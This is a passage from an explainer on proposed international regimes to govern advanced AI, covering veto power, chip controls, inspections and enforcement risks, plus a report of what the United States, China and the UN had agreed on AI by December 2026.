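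**Concentration of power.** The United States and China would be the first members of the governing council, and each could veto its decisions. The head of the technical body could immediately tighten the thresholds for 30 days if delay posed a security risk. The council might also be able to disable chips remotely, whereas the nuclear agency cannot shut down reactors. To protect their secrets, military and intelligence sites could get lighter inspections than civilian sites, possibly with fewer foreign inspectors. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any enforcement, which limits abuse by one state but does not help countries without a vote. Ansari cites research showing that many of these countries already worry about "AI protectionism" and American dominance.

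Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries perhaps two years. They propose refusing chips to countries outside the agreement, imposing sanctions and, as a last resort, disrupting a project by other means. This last step could start a conflict over a data centre whose purpose was unclear. The lowest thresholds would burden universities in member countries, while the least cooperative governments would not be inspected at all.

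### What governments had agreed by December 2026

No government had accepted international monitoring of AI clusters. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the United States and China agreed at a September summit in Washington to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November, but President Trump said his country was "not going to be putting on brakes". In Shenzhen in November, he and President Xi agreed that people should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. A few days after the Shenzhen meeting, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework on AI risks, with independent oversight, by the following year, according to The Brussels Times'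 *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*.
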